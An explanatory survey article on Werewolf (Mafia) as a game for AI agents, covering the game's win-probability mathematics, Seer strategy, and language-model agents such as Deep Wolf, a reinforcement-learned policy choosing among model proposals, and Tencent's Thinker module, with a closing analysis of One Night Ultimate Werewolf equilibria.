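# Werewolf agents built on language models: learned strategy, tournaments and play against humans

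## How Werewolf is played and what guessing would achieve

Werewolf is a party game of hidden identities. A few players secretly form a team of werewolves and know one another. Everyone else is on the village side and knows only their own role. At night the werewolves kill someone, and by day all the surviving players talk and then vote one player out. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, traces it to Mafia, a Russian game that Dimitry Davidoff created in 1986. Both names are still used for the same game. The role that Werewolf players usually call the Seer is called the "detective" in Mafia. Most of the mathematical work on the game calls it Mafia.

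### One night and one day

The seven-player version has two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three villagers with no special ability. The rules below come from *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), but the players and their moves are invented.

Suppose Players 2 and 5 are the werewolves, Player 3 is the Seer and Player 6 is the Doctor. The game opens at night, when everyone closes their eyes and the special roles act in secret. The werewolves choose to kill Player 4. The Seer chooses one player and learns whether that player is a werewolf. Player 3 checks Player 5 and learns that Player 5 is one. The Doctor chooses one player to protect, without knowing the werewolves' target. Player 6 protects Player 1, so in the morning everyone hears that Player 4 is dead. If Player 6 had protected Player 4, nobody would have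 died.

The six survivors now speak in turn, and they may lie about anything. Player 3 makes a role claim, announcing that she is the Seer and that Player 5 is a werewolf. Player 5 responds with a counter-claim, saying that he is the real Seer and that he checked Player 3 and found a werewolf. The game has only one Seer, so the other four players know that at least one of the two is lying. The day ends with the exile vote, in which each player names someone or abstains, and whoever gets the most votes leaves the game.

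If the players exile Player 5, one werewolf faces four opponents. If they exile Player 3, the village side loses its Seer and two werewolves face three opponents. The next kill then makes it two against two. This is called parity, and the werewolves win because the village side can no longer outvote them. The village side wins by exiling both werewolves before parity.

The other common line-up adds a fourth ordinary villager, making eight players. *Game Arena* (2026), which describes Kaggle's platform for matches between models, uses eight players and what it calls a classic rule set. Larger Chinese versions add more roles, whose powers Wang lists. The Witch can save the werewolves' victim once and poison someone once. When the Hunter is voted out, he eliminates another player too. The Guard protects players as the Doctor does, but in some versions cannot protect the same player two nights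 in a row. Rules also differ on whether an exiled player's identity is made public, which matters a good deal for what the survivors can infer.

### The odds if the village side only guesses

If nobody has a special ability and the village side learns nothing from the discussion, so that a random player is exiled each day, the village side's chance of winning can be calculated exactly.

With seven players, the first night leaves two werewolves against four villagers.

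- On the first day the draw hits a werewolf with probability 2/6, or 1/3. If it hits a villager instead, two werewolves face three villagers, the night's kill makes it two against two, and the game is over.
- If the draw did hit a werewolf, one werewolf faces four villagers, and after the night's kill, three. On the second day the draw must find the remaining werewolf, with probability 1/4. Any other result leaves one against two, and the next kill brings parity.

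The village side needs two correct exiles in a row, so it wins with probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%.

With eight players, the first day begins with two werewolves against five villagers. If the game lasts, seven people are alive on the first day, five on the second and three on the third. The village side can now afford one wrong exile, so it can win in three ways:

| Exiled, day by day | Probability |
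|---|---|
| Werewolf, werewolf | 2/7 × 1/5 = 6/105 |
| Werewolf, villager, werewolf | 2/7 × 4/5 × 1/3 = 8/105 |
| Villager, werewolf, werewolf | 5/7 × 2/5 × 1/3 = 10/105 |
| Total | 24/105 = 8/35, or 22.9% |

One extra villager nearly triples the village side's chance of winning, but a second lowers it again. The same calculation for nine players and two werewolves gives 5/32, or 15.6%. Migdał (2010) proved in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* that this alternation between odd and even totals is a general feature of the game. Wang's intuitive explanation is that an added villager sometimes gives the village side one more vote before the game ends, and otherwise only makes the draw more likely to hit an innocent player.

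If the Doctor saves the werewolves' target on the first night of a seven-player game, the village side's chance of winning rises from 8.3% to 22.9%, assuming that players vote by guessing and that there are no further saves. The save leaves two werewolves against five opponents in the morning, the same position as in the eight-player game after its first kill.

Exiling a player at random is the best the villagers can do when nobody has special abilities and the way people speak doesn't give them away. Migdał, following earlier work, argues that the villagers can force a fair draw as long as they are the majority. Everyone names a number at the same moment, the players divide the sum by the number of people present, and all villagers vote for the player whose assigned number equals the remainder. The villagers can't improve on this because the werewolves can behave just as villagers do.

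The villagers have to draw their target jointly. Wang points out that if each villager picks a target separately, the werewolves can spare each other and all vote for the same villager. Uncoordinated guessing therefore does worse than 1/12.

A village-side win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the line-up. A rate of 20% is more than twice what guessing achieves with seven players, but slightly less than what it achieves with eight. Real games also have a Seer and a Doctor, who should raise the village side's win rate above these figures even when the discussion is poor. Beating the seven-player figure of 8.3% is thus weak evidence that the agents reason well. Falling below it suggests that something in the discussion or voting is helping the werewolves.

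### How many werewolves make an even game

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) asked in *Mafia* how many werewolves would give both sides comparable chances of winning. In a game of R players without a Seer, the number is on the order of √R. In their simulations, the break-even point was near 0.643√R, or about 64 werewolves among 10,000 players. A team many times √R almost always wins, and one that is a small fraction of √R almost always loses.

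*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) showed that the theorem as published does not imply the square-root conclusion. Yao constructed a hypothetical win probability that meets the theorem's conditions (after a small correction) but gives an even game only when the werewolves are a sizeable share of all players. He then gave a different proof of the square-root conclusion, using upper and lower bounds on the werewolves' chance of winning.

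Braverman and colleagues proved that when the village has even one Seer, the werewolves must make up a fixed share of the players to keep a real chance of winning, however large the game. A team of order √R, where R is the number of players, can compete with a village that has no Seer, but with a Seer in play it becomes nearly certain to lose as R increases.

In their strategy for the village, the most useful information is who is innocent. A Seer can expect to survive long enough to check about half of the werewolves, but exiling that half does not help much, because the other half of a large team would still beat an uninformed village. So the Seer keeps quiet for a while, checks players at random, and lists the ones she finds innocent. She sends the list privately to everyone on it and then asks to be exiled. Her exile reveals her role, which proves the list is genuine, and the players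 on it can then coordinate their votes in secret, as the werewolves coordinate their kills.

Little of this carries over directly to a game with seven seats. Braverman and colleagues' game starts with a day, reveals each exiled player's identity, continues past parity, and allows private messages and anonymous ballots. In Xu and colleagues' game, every daytime statement is public, and a Seer may die after one or two checks. Braverman and colleagues do offer a strategy that works without secret channels, but they could guarantee it a success rate only barely above 1 in 108, even when the opposing team makes up less than 1/72 of the players. That rate is a lower bound, and the true figure may be much better. The square-root law also describes very large groups, so the exact odds are more appropriate for seven or eight players.

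### The Seer's problem

Wang simulated games of a size people actually play, under a rule that nobody may falsely claim to be the Seer. With eight players, including two werewolves and one Seer but no Doctor, the village side wins 47% of the time if the Seer reveals everything in the second round. Wang's formula above gives 8/35, or about 23%, for the same game without a Seer, so the Seer's honest information roughly doubles the village side's chance.

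Each night the Seer waits before revealing her role, she can check another player, but she also risks dying before she shares what she has learned. Once she speaks, the werewolves know to kill her next, and then they target the villagers she has cleared. In larger games she should wait longer. With twelve villagers and two werewolves, Wang finds that the fourth round is the best time to reveal. Wang leaves out the Doctor, who would reduce the risk to the Seer because a believable claim also shows the Doctor whom to protect.

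Of course, real Werewolf has no honesty rule. Any player can claim to be the Seer, and a werewolf under accusation has every reason to. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, provides the first provably optimal play for a game with a Seer in which players may lie about it, though only against a single werewolf. The village side uses cryptography to let the Seer announce herself anonymously, with the other players submitting messages at the same time. The lone werewolf must then choose:

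- If he poses as a villager, the only Seer message is genuine, and the village side can follow its instructions without knowing who sent it.
- If he sends a Seer message of his own, there are two claimants, so everyone else must be innocent. The players exile one claimant and, if that was the wrong one, the other on the following day. With five or more players this wins every time.

The werewolf's best response to this strategy is to pose as a villager. Brand's calculations suggest that the werewolf's chance of winning then approaches 1/n when the number of players, n, is odd and 1.5/n when it is even, although Brand has not proved this. With 100 players, that would be about 1.5%, compared with about 16% when there is no Seer.

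The argument fails with two werewolves, because one can counter-claim while the other hides among the villagers. Optimal play for that case, which includes both common line-ups, remains an open problem. The invented game above shows why the counter-claim is a strong reply. Players 3 and 5 both claim to be the Seer. Exiling one of them at random would remove a werewolf half the time, compared with one in three for a blind draw. But the village side cannot test the claims by exiling both players. If it exiles the true Seer first, it loses that night unless the Doctor makes a save. Even if it chooses correctly, the other werewolf, Player 2, is still in the game. Much therefore depends on whether the others can tell which claimant to believe.

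Later sections examine three abilities: being believed or judging correctly whom to believe, voting together, and staying consistent. In the example, the four village-side players hold a majority of the six votes, but if they each vote for a different person, the two werewolves can exile anyone they like with two votes. Having claimed to be the Seer, Player 5 must invent a new check every morning, and each must be consistent with the deaths so far and everything he has already said.

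### Agents before conversational models

Programs played Werewolf for years before they could converse in ordinary language. The main venue was AIWolf, a Japanese contest whose agents mostly communicate through a fixed protocol, choosing from predefined kinds of statement instead of writing sentences. This makes the game tractable for ordinary machine learning. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (Shibata, Miki and Nakamura, 2023) cites one protocol agent trained with deep reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and another method that infers players' roles with a statistical classifier. But a protocol removes most of what makes the human game hard, because agents don't have to word their lies or judge other players' phrasing.

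Shibata and colleagues' agent, Deep Wolf, played against people in English sentences. Their game has five players: two ordinary villagers, a Seer, a werewolf and a betrayer, who sides with the werewolf but appears as a villager when the Seer checks. They collected 48 games among 15 human participants and used 32 for training, which they expanded into 3,840 examples by taking each player's viewpoint and shuffling the player numbers. They trained a small language model on these examples to estimate the probability of winning from the conversation so far and a possible next move. At each turn, Deep Wolf picked its sentence from about 100 that humans had used in the same role, choosing the one with the highest estimate.

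Against human players, Deep Wolf won 56% of its games as a villager and 44% as a betrayer, close to the human averages of 55% and 45%. It won 25% as the Seer, compared with 60% for humans, and 29% as the werewolf, compared with 52%. Shibata and colleagues do not say how many games each rate is based on, and many of the individual human rates are exactly 0 or 1, which suggests very few games per role. The villager result is also less impressive because a villager wins or loses with the Seer and the other villager, who were both human here.

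The one game they print in full also shows how hard it is to credit a win to the agent. Deep Wolf, playing the werewolf, twice produced nearly the same sentence about leaving a suspected betrayer alone, naming a different player each time. The human Seer claimed her role on the first day and correctly exposed Deep Wolf on the second, when only three players remained. The betrayer announced himself and won the game for Deep Wolf by joining it in voting against the Seer.

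## A learned policy that chooses among moves proposed by a language model

Deep Wolf could say only what human players had already said. Large language models removed that restriction because they can write a new sentence for any situation. In the autumn of 2023, two teams from Tsinghua University in Beijing released Werewolf agents built on such models. One team guided its model only through prompts, while the other added a small network that learned, by playing, which of the model's suggestions to act on.

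### Learning through the prompt alone

*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompted agent, which uses instructions to a language model to play, without any training on the game. The agent ran on OpenAI's unmodified gpt-3.5-turbo. The lead author, Yuzhuang Xu, is not the Zelai Xu who led the other team, whose paper supplied the seven-player rules in the example of Players 2 and 5. Yuzhuang Xu's game also has seven players, but a Witch and a Guard replace the Doctor and one ordinary villager.

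The main obstacle was memory. The model could read only a limited amount of text at once, and the log of a game soon outgrew that limit. Before an agent speaks, the program therefore puts together a shorter text from three sources:

- The 15 most recent messages.
- Older messages that simple rules rank as informative. A message that tells the agent its own role scores 5, news of an elimination scores 4, and a claim or guess about someone's role scores 3.
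- A "reflection", which is a short summary of the situation in the model's own words. To write it, the model first answers seven questions, using whatever earlier messages a search program finds for each. It picks five from a prepared list (whether the Seer is still alive, for instance) and makes up the other two.

The agent also draws on past games. After each game, the program stores each thing a player said or did, with the reflection that came before it and a score. If the game ended on day T, a winner's entries score 1,000 − T and a loser's score T, so fast wins rank highest and fast defeats lowest. In a later game, the agent retrieves up to 50 stored entries whose reflections resemble its current one. It treats the lowest-scoring entry as a bad example and those near the median as probably good ones, and asks the model what separates them. It then adds the answer to the prompt as a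 sentence of advice.

Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues gave this advice only to the village side. They built pools of experience from 10, 20, 30 and 40 earlier games and played 50 games in each condition. The pools from 10 and 20 games raised the village side's win rate and made games last longer, but larger pools brought no clear further gain. A win rate from 50 games has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so even the early improvement is an imprecise estimate. The team intended the werewolves, which had no pool, to be a fixed baseline, but their behaviour also changed once the villagers played differently.

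The scoring rule is probably part of the problem. All of a player's entries from one game get the same score, so a foolish vote by an eventual winner counts for as much as the move that won the game. Yuzhuang Xu's team also suspected that sparse and indirect feedback was to blame. The advice was also sometimes too vague to constrain the model's play. One example tells the Witch to "use your drugs wisely based on your observations and reflections".

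### Action bias

Zelai Xu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in October 2023, thought that better memory and reasoning would not be enough. A language model can identify the right strategy and still fail to follow it. GPT-4 reasons correctly that a rock-paper-scissors player should choose at random, but it favours Rock when it plays. An opponent who notices can exploit this by playing Paper more often.

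The language model shows action bias, a tendency to favour certain moves for reasons unrelated to strategy. Zelai Xu's team attributes this bias to the model's training text. It matters in Werewolf because the best move is often an unpredictable one.

Their clearest example is an endgame in which one werewolf, the Seer and the Doctor remain, and all three know each other's roles. If the werewolf's next kill succeeds, it reaches parity and wins. If the Doctor protects the right person, he and the Seer can vote the werewolf out in the morning. Suppose the werewolf attacks the Doctor with probability p and the Seer with probability 1 − p. A Doctor who has worked out p will protect the more likely target, and so will succeed with probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. This is lowest, at one half, when the werewolf chooses between them with equal probability. When the team gave gpt-3.5-turbo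 this situation ten times, it attacked the Doctor nine times. The sample is small, but a Doctor who always protected himself would have blocked nine of the ten attacks.

The language model was biased toward caution in open discussion. Werewolves tried to stay unnoticed, and Seers hesitated to share what they knew. The team therefore kept the model for reasoning and writing sentences but no longer let it make the final decision.

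### Sorting what players say

The agent first has to work out whom to believe. It breaks the game log into items and labels each one a fact, a potential truth or a potential deception. Facts are what the agent knows for certain, such as its own role, its own night actions, the morning announcements and the votes. It labels other players' statements potential truths or potential deceptions, depending on how reliable each speaker seems.

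For each of the other players, the language model writes down its reasoning, the most likely role, its confidence in that guess from 5 (a pure guess) to 10 (certain), and the items in the log that support it. The program turns the guess into a reliability score between 1 and 10:

- If the guess is any role other than werewolf, reliability equals the confidence.
- If the guess is werewolf, reliability equals 11 minus the confidence.

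Statements from players who score above 6 become potential truths, and all others become potential deceptions. Confidence is never below 5, so a suspected werewolf can score at most 6, and the agent never classes that player's statements as potential truths. A player whom the model labels a villager on a pure guess scores 5, so that player's statements also start out as potential deceptions.

In the invented game, Player 1 is an ordinary villager who has just heard Players 3 and 5 both claim to be the Seer. If the model predicts with confidence 8 that Player 3 is the Seer, her report that Player 5 is a werewolf counts as a potential truth. If it also predicts with confidence 8 that Player 5 is a werewolf, his reliability is 11 − 8 = 3, and his counter-claim counts as a potential deception.

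The next round of guesses is based on the sorted log and determines how the log is sorted next. The program also deletes statements that the model never cites as evidence, which keeps the log short. This process can correct an early mistake when new facts come in, but it can also reinforce one. If Player 1 had begun by trusting Player 5, the true Seer's report would have entered the next round labelled as a likely lie.

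### Proposing moves and choosing one

Next the language model proposes three different moves. For night actions and votes, it generates all three from a single prompt. For public statements, where wording and tactics vary more, the program prompts it for one at a time, each strategically different from those before it. The team found that this produced better and more varied statements but required more calls to the model. In one example, a werewolf who suspects that Player 1 is the Seer gets three options: pretend to be the Seer and accuse Player 1, cast doubt on two other players, or say little and watch.

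Three was a practical number of proposals. To measure how much variety each extra proposal added, the team turned the proposals into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and took the distance from the new proposal to its nearest neighbour. The second and third proposals added a good deal of variety, and the fourth and fifth added less. Sometimes there is no fourth option, as when five players are left and two are werewolves, which leaves only three people to kill.

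The policy, a small neural network, then gives each proposal a probability. An ordinary game-playing network has a fixed list of outputs, one for each legal move. That can't work here, because the moves are sentences that did not exist until a moment ago. So the program converts the agent's view of the game into one vector and each proposal, together with the reasoning behind it, into another. A further vector holds basic information such as the player's number and role. The network passes all of these through an attention layer, which adjusts each vector in the light of the others. If s is the adjusted vector for the state of the game and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are those for the proposals, the probability of choosing proposal i is, apart from any constant scaling,

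P(i) = exp(s · aᵢ) / [exp(s · a₁) + exp(s · a₂) + exp(s · a₃)]

The dot product s · aᵢ is a number that grows as the two vectors align more closely. If the three dot products were 2, 1 and 0, the agent would choose the first proposal with probability 0.67, the second with 0.24 and the third with 0.09. Choosing at random in this way lets the agent stay unpredictable while still preferring better moves. The network receives no information about the order of the proposals, so it can't favour one because it came first.

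### Training against a varied population

Zelai Xu and colleagues trained only this network, using reinforcement learning, and left the language model unchanged. Each winner received 100 points and each loser lost 100. To speed up learning, they added rewards of up to 5 points for useful events during the game, such as a successful kill, a save by the Doctor, the Seer's discovery of a werewolf, or a vote against the right player. The network therefore received feedback much more often than in Yuzhuang Xu's system, which gave a single score per game.

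An agent that trains only against its latest self can go round in circles, as a rock-paper-scissors player might move from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back without getting any better. The team therefore used population-based training. In each game, copies of the current policy fill four of the seven seats, and the other three go to players drawn from a pool. The pool starts with six prompted agents that have fixed styles:

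| Werewolf styles | Village-side styles |
|---|---|
| Lies low and follows others | Hides its role to gather information |
| Joins in the hunt for werewolves | Reveals its role once it knows something important |
| Accuses others to cause confusion | Plays without any instruction on style |

During training, the team adds earlier saved copies of the policy to the pool. The team also shuffles the seats between sides, so the learning agent meets these styles as teammates and as opponents. In a separate test, a version trained only by self-play, with the latest policy in all seven seats, won less often on both sides than the version trained with the pool.

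### Three situations where the policy changed the choice

To see what the network had learned, the team compared the agent's choices with and without it in three situations.

On the first night the werewolves know nothing about who holds which role, so they should pick a victim at random. Without the policy, they killed the player numbered 0 with probability 0.38 and the player numbered 5 with probability 0.01. With it, the choice was close to uniform, and no seat drew more than 0.17 of the attacks. (The werewolves have only five legal targets in any one game, so a figure below 0.20 must be an average over games in which they sat in different places.)

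The second situation is the Doctor's choice on the same night. His best move is to protect himself. If the werewolves choose at random among five targets, protecting himself blocks the kill with probability 1/5. If he instead protects one of the other six players at random, the probability is 2/3 × 1/5, or about 13%, because two of those six are werewolves. The Doctor protected someone else with probability 0.38 without the policy, and protected himself with probability 0.94 when using it.

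In the third situation, two players claim to be the Seer, and an ordinary villager must vote or abstain. The villager abstained with probability 0.69 without the policy, but rarely abstained with it and tended to vote for the impostor.

These changes differ in value. The werewolves' habit of killing the player in the same seat hurts them only against a Doctor who has noticed it. Roles are dealt at random, so a Doctor who always protects himself will, on average, block a predictable kill as often as a random one. The Doctor's new habit is a small improvement, raising the chance of a first-night save against random kills from about 17% to just under 20%.

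Abstaining is much more harmful. In the invented game, Players 1, 6 and 7 must decide between the rival Seers, Players 3 and 5. If each abstains independently with probability 0.69, all three abstain about a third of the time (0.69³ = 0.33). Player 3 then casts the only vote against Player 5, the two werewolves vote against Player 3, and the village side loses its Seer.

The training did not remove the habit completely. In one of the full games that Zelai Xu's team prints, the Seer exposes a werewolf on the first day and the others vote it out. On the second day, the Seer, the Doctor, a villager and the other werewolf remain. The Doctor has stated his role on both days, and nobody has contradicted him. The villager and the werewolf still vote for the Doctor, while the Doctor votes for the werewolf and the Seer abstains. If the Seer had voted for the werewolf, the vote would have been a tie,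 which the rules settle at random. The Doctor is voted out, the werewolf kills the Seer that night, and the village side loses.

### The round-robin

Zelai Xu and colleagues tested the agent in a round-robin, a tournament in which every entrant meets every other. They entered four agents in the first version of the paper and five in the published one. Each ordered pairing played 100 games, with one agent in all five village-side seats and the other in both werewolf seats. The opponents included:

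- A "vanilla" agent, in which the language model reads the game log and answers directly.
- The prompted agent of Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues.
- An "atomic" agent, which also has a trained policy but chooses from 13 fixed instructions, such as "claim to be the Seer" or "target player 4". The language model then turns the chosen instruction into speech.

The full agent had the highest win rate on both sides against every opponent, in some cases by a large margin. Against vanilla werewolves, the village side won 22% of games when vanilla agents played it and 46% when the full agent did. Each figure comes from 100 games, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

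The atomic agent lost even though it too had a trained policy, so a policy is of limited use if the moves it chooses among are too coarse. When a werewolf's teammate is accused, for example, the werewolf could defend him, change the subject or join the accusers, and each may be right at a different moment. None of the atomic agent's 13 instructions reliably produces any of these moves. The full agent's proposals can be as specific as the situation requires. In one printed case, a werewolf tries to look innocent by voting against a teammate who is already likely to be eliminated.

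The win over Yuzhuang Xu's agent is weaker evidence because that agent was designed for a game with a Witch and a Guard. Here it played with a different set of roles, in a tournament run by the team behind a competing system.

In another test, the tournament agents played the village side against the full agent as werewolves, with and without speech. They won between 16% and 30% of their games when they could talk, and 4% to 6% when they submitted an empty statement every day. The silent teams did worse than the 8.3% expected from guessing, even though they had a Seer and a Doctor. However, the 8.3% assumes that the villagers all vote for the same randomly chosen player, which they cannot arrange without talking. The werewolves could still talk, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much harm silence would do if it applied to everyone.

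### What each part contributes

The team also removed the agent's parts one after another and played each reduced version against the full agent.

| Version | Win rate as village side | Win rate as werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 30% | 70% |
| Three proposals, but the language model chooses | 23% | 61% |
| Sorting and role guesses, one proposal | 22% | 61% |
| Language model alone | 16% | 54% |

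The two figures in the top row describe the same contest from opposite sides, because there the full agent is playing itself.

Sorting statements and guessing roles adds 6 points as the village side and 7 as werewolves. The learned policy adds another 7 and 9. Three proposals without the policy add one point for the village side and nothing for the werewolves, as one would expect if action bias is the problem. When the same language model picks among the proposals, it can keep picking the cautious or familiar move it would have made without them. The proposals become valuable when the choice is made by something that favors different moves. Choosing at random would make the agent harder to predict, but it would play bad proposals as often as good ones.

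The individual steps in the table are less certain than they look. If each figure rests on 100 games, as in the team's other tests of this kind, its standard error is between 4 and 5 percentage points, so a difference of 7 or 9 points between two versions could be luck. The fall from the full agent to the language model alone, 14 points on one side and 16 on the other, is harder to attribute to luck. Both sides also show the same pattern, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

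A further experiment separated speech from other moves. When the policy chose only votes and night actions, and the language model wrote a single statement on its own, the village side won 28% of games and the werewolves 66%. Letting the policy choose statements as well raised these to the full agent's 30% and 70%. Most of the village side's gain therefore came from better votes and night actions, while the choice of statement mattered somewhat more to the werewolves. Zelai Xu's team offers the sensible explanation that villagers can mostly tell the truth, while werewolves have to invent something convincing, but the differences are too small to prove it.

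The full agent wins 30% of its games as the village side, more than three times the 8.3% expected from guessing. Part of that margin comes from the special roles. If the Doctor protects himself on the first night and the werewolves choose their victim at random, he saves the victim one time in five. With blind voting and no later saves, the village side's chance of winning is then 1/5 × 22.9% + 4/5 × 8.3%, or about 11%. If the Seer's checks roughly double that, as in Wang's simulations, a village that played competently but without clever strategy would win perhaps 22% of its games. The agent's 30% is a moderate improvement on that.

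But the village side with the 30% win rate wins 46% against vanilla werewolves, so a low figure in the top row partly reflects stronger opposition, and neither win rate is an absolute measure of the agent's skill.

### How far the result carries

The policy takes only text vectors as input, so the team could attach it to other language models without retraining. They trained it with gpt-3.5-turbo, then used it with three models that had not been part of its training, again playing against the full agent. The average win rate rose from 23% to 35% for GPT-4, and among two smaller models, from 14% to 19% for Meta's LLaMA-7B and from 11% to 21% for ChatGLM-6B. GPT-4 was by far the strongest of the three and gained the most, which is some evidence that greater ability alone did not remove action bias. All of these models date from 2023, and the result doesn't show whether later ones need the same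 help.

The policy carried over less clearly to games of other sizes. It raised the win rate from 18% to 23% with six players and from 27% to 30% with eight, but both gains are within the team's reported uncertainty. The team did not expect the policy to work after a larger change, such as a new winning condition, without retraining.

Most of these tests measure success against the full agent. Its policy trained by playing with and against copies of itself, so it may have learned to exploit the habits of similar agents. Opponents unlike these agents provide a better check. The team ran experiments with 160 human participants, which belong with the other comparisons with people.

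The most basic limit is that the network can reject a bad proposal but cannot write a better one. Zelai Xu's team reports, for example, that its werewolves sometimes revealed their role in discussion. The model had to reason as a werewolf and then speak as a villager, and it occasionally included in its speech what it was supposed to keep hidden. With three proposals, the policy could usually avoid the one that contained the slip, but if all three were poor, it had to play one of them.

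Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), a team with the same lead author, focused on this limit in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*. They wrote that the earlier method had only partly dealt with action bias and had left most of the possible strategies unexplored, because a fixed language model still supplied every candidate. Even an agent that chose perfectly among those candidates could lose to an opponent who used a statement it had never considered. They therefore trained the language model too, so that its proposals would change.

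## Learning strategy over categories of speech

Game-solving algorithms, such as the ones behind strong poker programs, need a short list of moves. They keep a number for each move in each situation, try the moves many times, and shift toward the ones that work better. Votes and night kills in Werewolf suit these algorithms because a player has only a handful of targets. Speech doesn't suit them because players rarely repeat a sentence exactly, so an algorithm that treated every sentence as a separate move would never try any one of them often enough to learn how well it works.

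One way to avoid this problem is to sort speech into categories. The algorithm learns which category to use, and a language model writes the sentence. The atomic agent, with its 13 fixed instructions, worked this way and lost to an agent that chose among freely written proposals. Three teams have tried better categories.

### A reasoning module between two language models

In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent found that language models could report what a speaker had literally claimed. The models could also write a convincing speech when told, for example, to pose as the Seer and accuse Player 3. But they were poor at deciding whom to believe and planning what to say, so the team gave those two tasks to a separate network, the Thinker. One language model, the Listener, turns speeches into data for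 the Thinker, and another, the Presenter, turns the Thinker's decisions into speeches.

The team's game has nine players: three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Hunter. The werewolves win by eliminating either all the ordinary villagers or all the special roles, so the game does not end when they equal the village side in number. The team recorded about 18,800 games on Fanlang, an online platform where people play by voice, and used speech recognition to transcribe about 6,000 hours of talk into 260,000 speeches. The village side won 49.3% of the games.

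The Listener first summarizes each speech in fewer than 200 words. It then fills in a table with a row for each player and a column for each kind of claim about a player, such as being a werewolf, being the Seer or deserving a vote. Each cell has a short list of possible values. In the invented game, the Listener would record from Player 5's counter-claim that Player 5 is the Seer, that he checked Player 3, and that Player 3 is a werewolf. It does not judge whether any of this is true.

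The Thinker plans its own speech in the same form. Instead of choosing from unlimited possible sentences, it makes a fixed number of small choices, one per cell, which an ordinary learning algorithm can handle. The Thinker also outputs a vote or night action and a private guess at every player's role.

Wu's team reports that its categories cover 96% of what the Listener extracted from the human games. This includes 16% that the system labels as irrelevant, so the categories with game content cover about 80%.

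The Thinker learns partly by imitation, replaying human games and raising the probability of whatever the human did or said. It also learns by reinforcement, playing against other versions of itself. On average, the latest version plays three of the nine seats, and versions drawn from the last 500 saved copies play the other six. The werewolf network trains for five rounds for every one the village network gets, because deception proved harder to learn. Rewards come from winning and from useful moves such as a correct vote. A werewolf also earns a reward when the village-side players privately become more inclined to think it has an innocent role, and this reward is four times as large if that role is the Seer rather than a villager.

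The self-play games contain no sentences. One Thinker's planned claims go directly to the other Thinkers, as if the Listener had already extracted them. This makes training fast, but the Thinker gets no feedback on how well a claim works once it is put into words.

When Wu and colleagues let the weight on imitating human play fall to zero, the werewolves stopped claiming to be the Seer, even though that disguise carried a larger reward. The team attributes this to a false Seer claim being hard to pull off and hard for reinforcement learning to improve, so the werewolves pose as villagers instead. A tactic can therefore disappear from self-play because it is hard to learn, even if a skilled player could make it work. The team kept a small weight on imitation until the end of training.

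The Presenter drafts a speech from the planned claims and the state of the game. The Listener then identifies the claims in the draft. If the speaker's claims about itself differ from the plan, the Presenter writes another draft. After too many failures, a rule-based program supplies the speech.

### What the module added

To test deduction, the team took 300 of the human games and asked each agent to vote as a villager would. The human players identified werewolves most accurately, followed by the Thinker. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to get worse on later days, as speeches accumulated, while the Thinker improved.

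Ten people who knew the game well judged about 2,000 speeches generated without the read-back check. They marked a speech illegal if it contained an obvious blunder, such as a werewolf admitting its role or a player proposing a vote against himself. With GPT-4 as the werewolf, the share of legal speeches rose from 67% to 96% when the Thinker supplied the plan. With GPT-3.5 and the same Thinker, it rose only from 25% to 29%.

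The full games mixed several agents at random in the nine seats, with about 600 games for each mixture. Adding the Thinker raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 37% to 47% in one mixture and from 33% to 45% in another. GPT-4 gained much less, from 38% to 41% and from 43% to 46%. Players on the same side win or lose together, so 600 games give a standard error of around 2 percentage points, and GPT-4's gains could be partly luck. Mixed teams also make the agents harder to compare, because a good agent's wins raise its teammates' ratings too. A small language model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the human speeches, did about as well with the Thinker as GPT-4 did. In another 200 games with one human and eight agents, the human had no clear advantage.

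### Honest and deceptive tactics in One Night Ultimate Werewolf

*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer categories and a different game, One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has only one night, one discussion and one vote. Some roles move cards during the night, so players can change sides without knowing it. The Robber, for example, may swap his card with another player's and look at the new one. He joins the side on his new card, and the other player becomes the Robber, who is on the village side. The village side wins if the vote kills a werewolf.

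The team solved a small case by hand. Players 1 and 2 start as werewolves and Player 3 as the Robber, and everyone knows that these are the three cards. The werewolves could vote Player 3 out together. But if he has swapped cards with one of them, he is now a werewolf, and if they kill him, the player whose card he took wins and the other loses. Neither Player 1 nor Player 2 knows whether he is still a werewolf.

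Without discussion, the game has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Robber, Player 3, swaps cards with Player 1 or Player 2 at random and votes for that player, while Players 1 and 2 vote for each other. The player whose card was taken gets two votes and dies. Because the swap moved that player to the village side, Player 3, now a werewolf, always wins. Players 1 and 2 each win half the time.

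Now let Player 3 speak before the vote. Suppose that after hearing him, both original werewolves believe with probability α that he did not swap with anyone. Jin and colleagues show that there is then an equilibrium in which each of them votes for Player 3 with probability

q = (1 − 2α) / 2α

and Player 3's expected payoff is 1 − q − q², where 1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss.

| Belief that he did not swap (α) | Chance that each werewolf votes for him (q) | His payoff |
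|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 1 | −1 |

Player 3's payoff depends on what the other two players believe he did at night, not on what he actually did. The same action can lead to a certain win or a certain loss, and his best strategy is to leave them thinking it equally likely that he swapped and that he didn't.

The formula holds only for α between 1/4 and 1/2, with further limits on how the werewolves divide their remaining suspicion. The analysis also assumes the beliefs rather than deriving them from anything Player 3 says. Listeners who understood the game would know which belief suits him and might discount his words. His best payoff with discussion is 1, the same as without it, so talking can preserve or lower his payoff but cannot raise it. If everyone ignores the discussion, the equilibrium from the game without discussion still holds.

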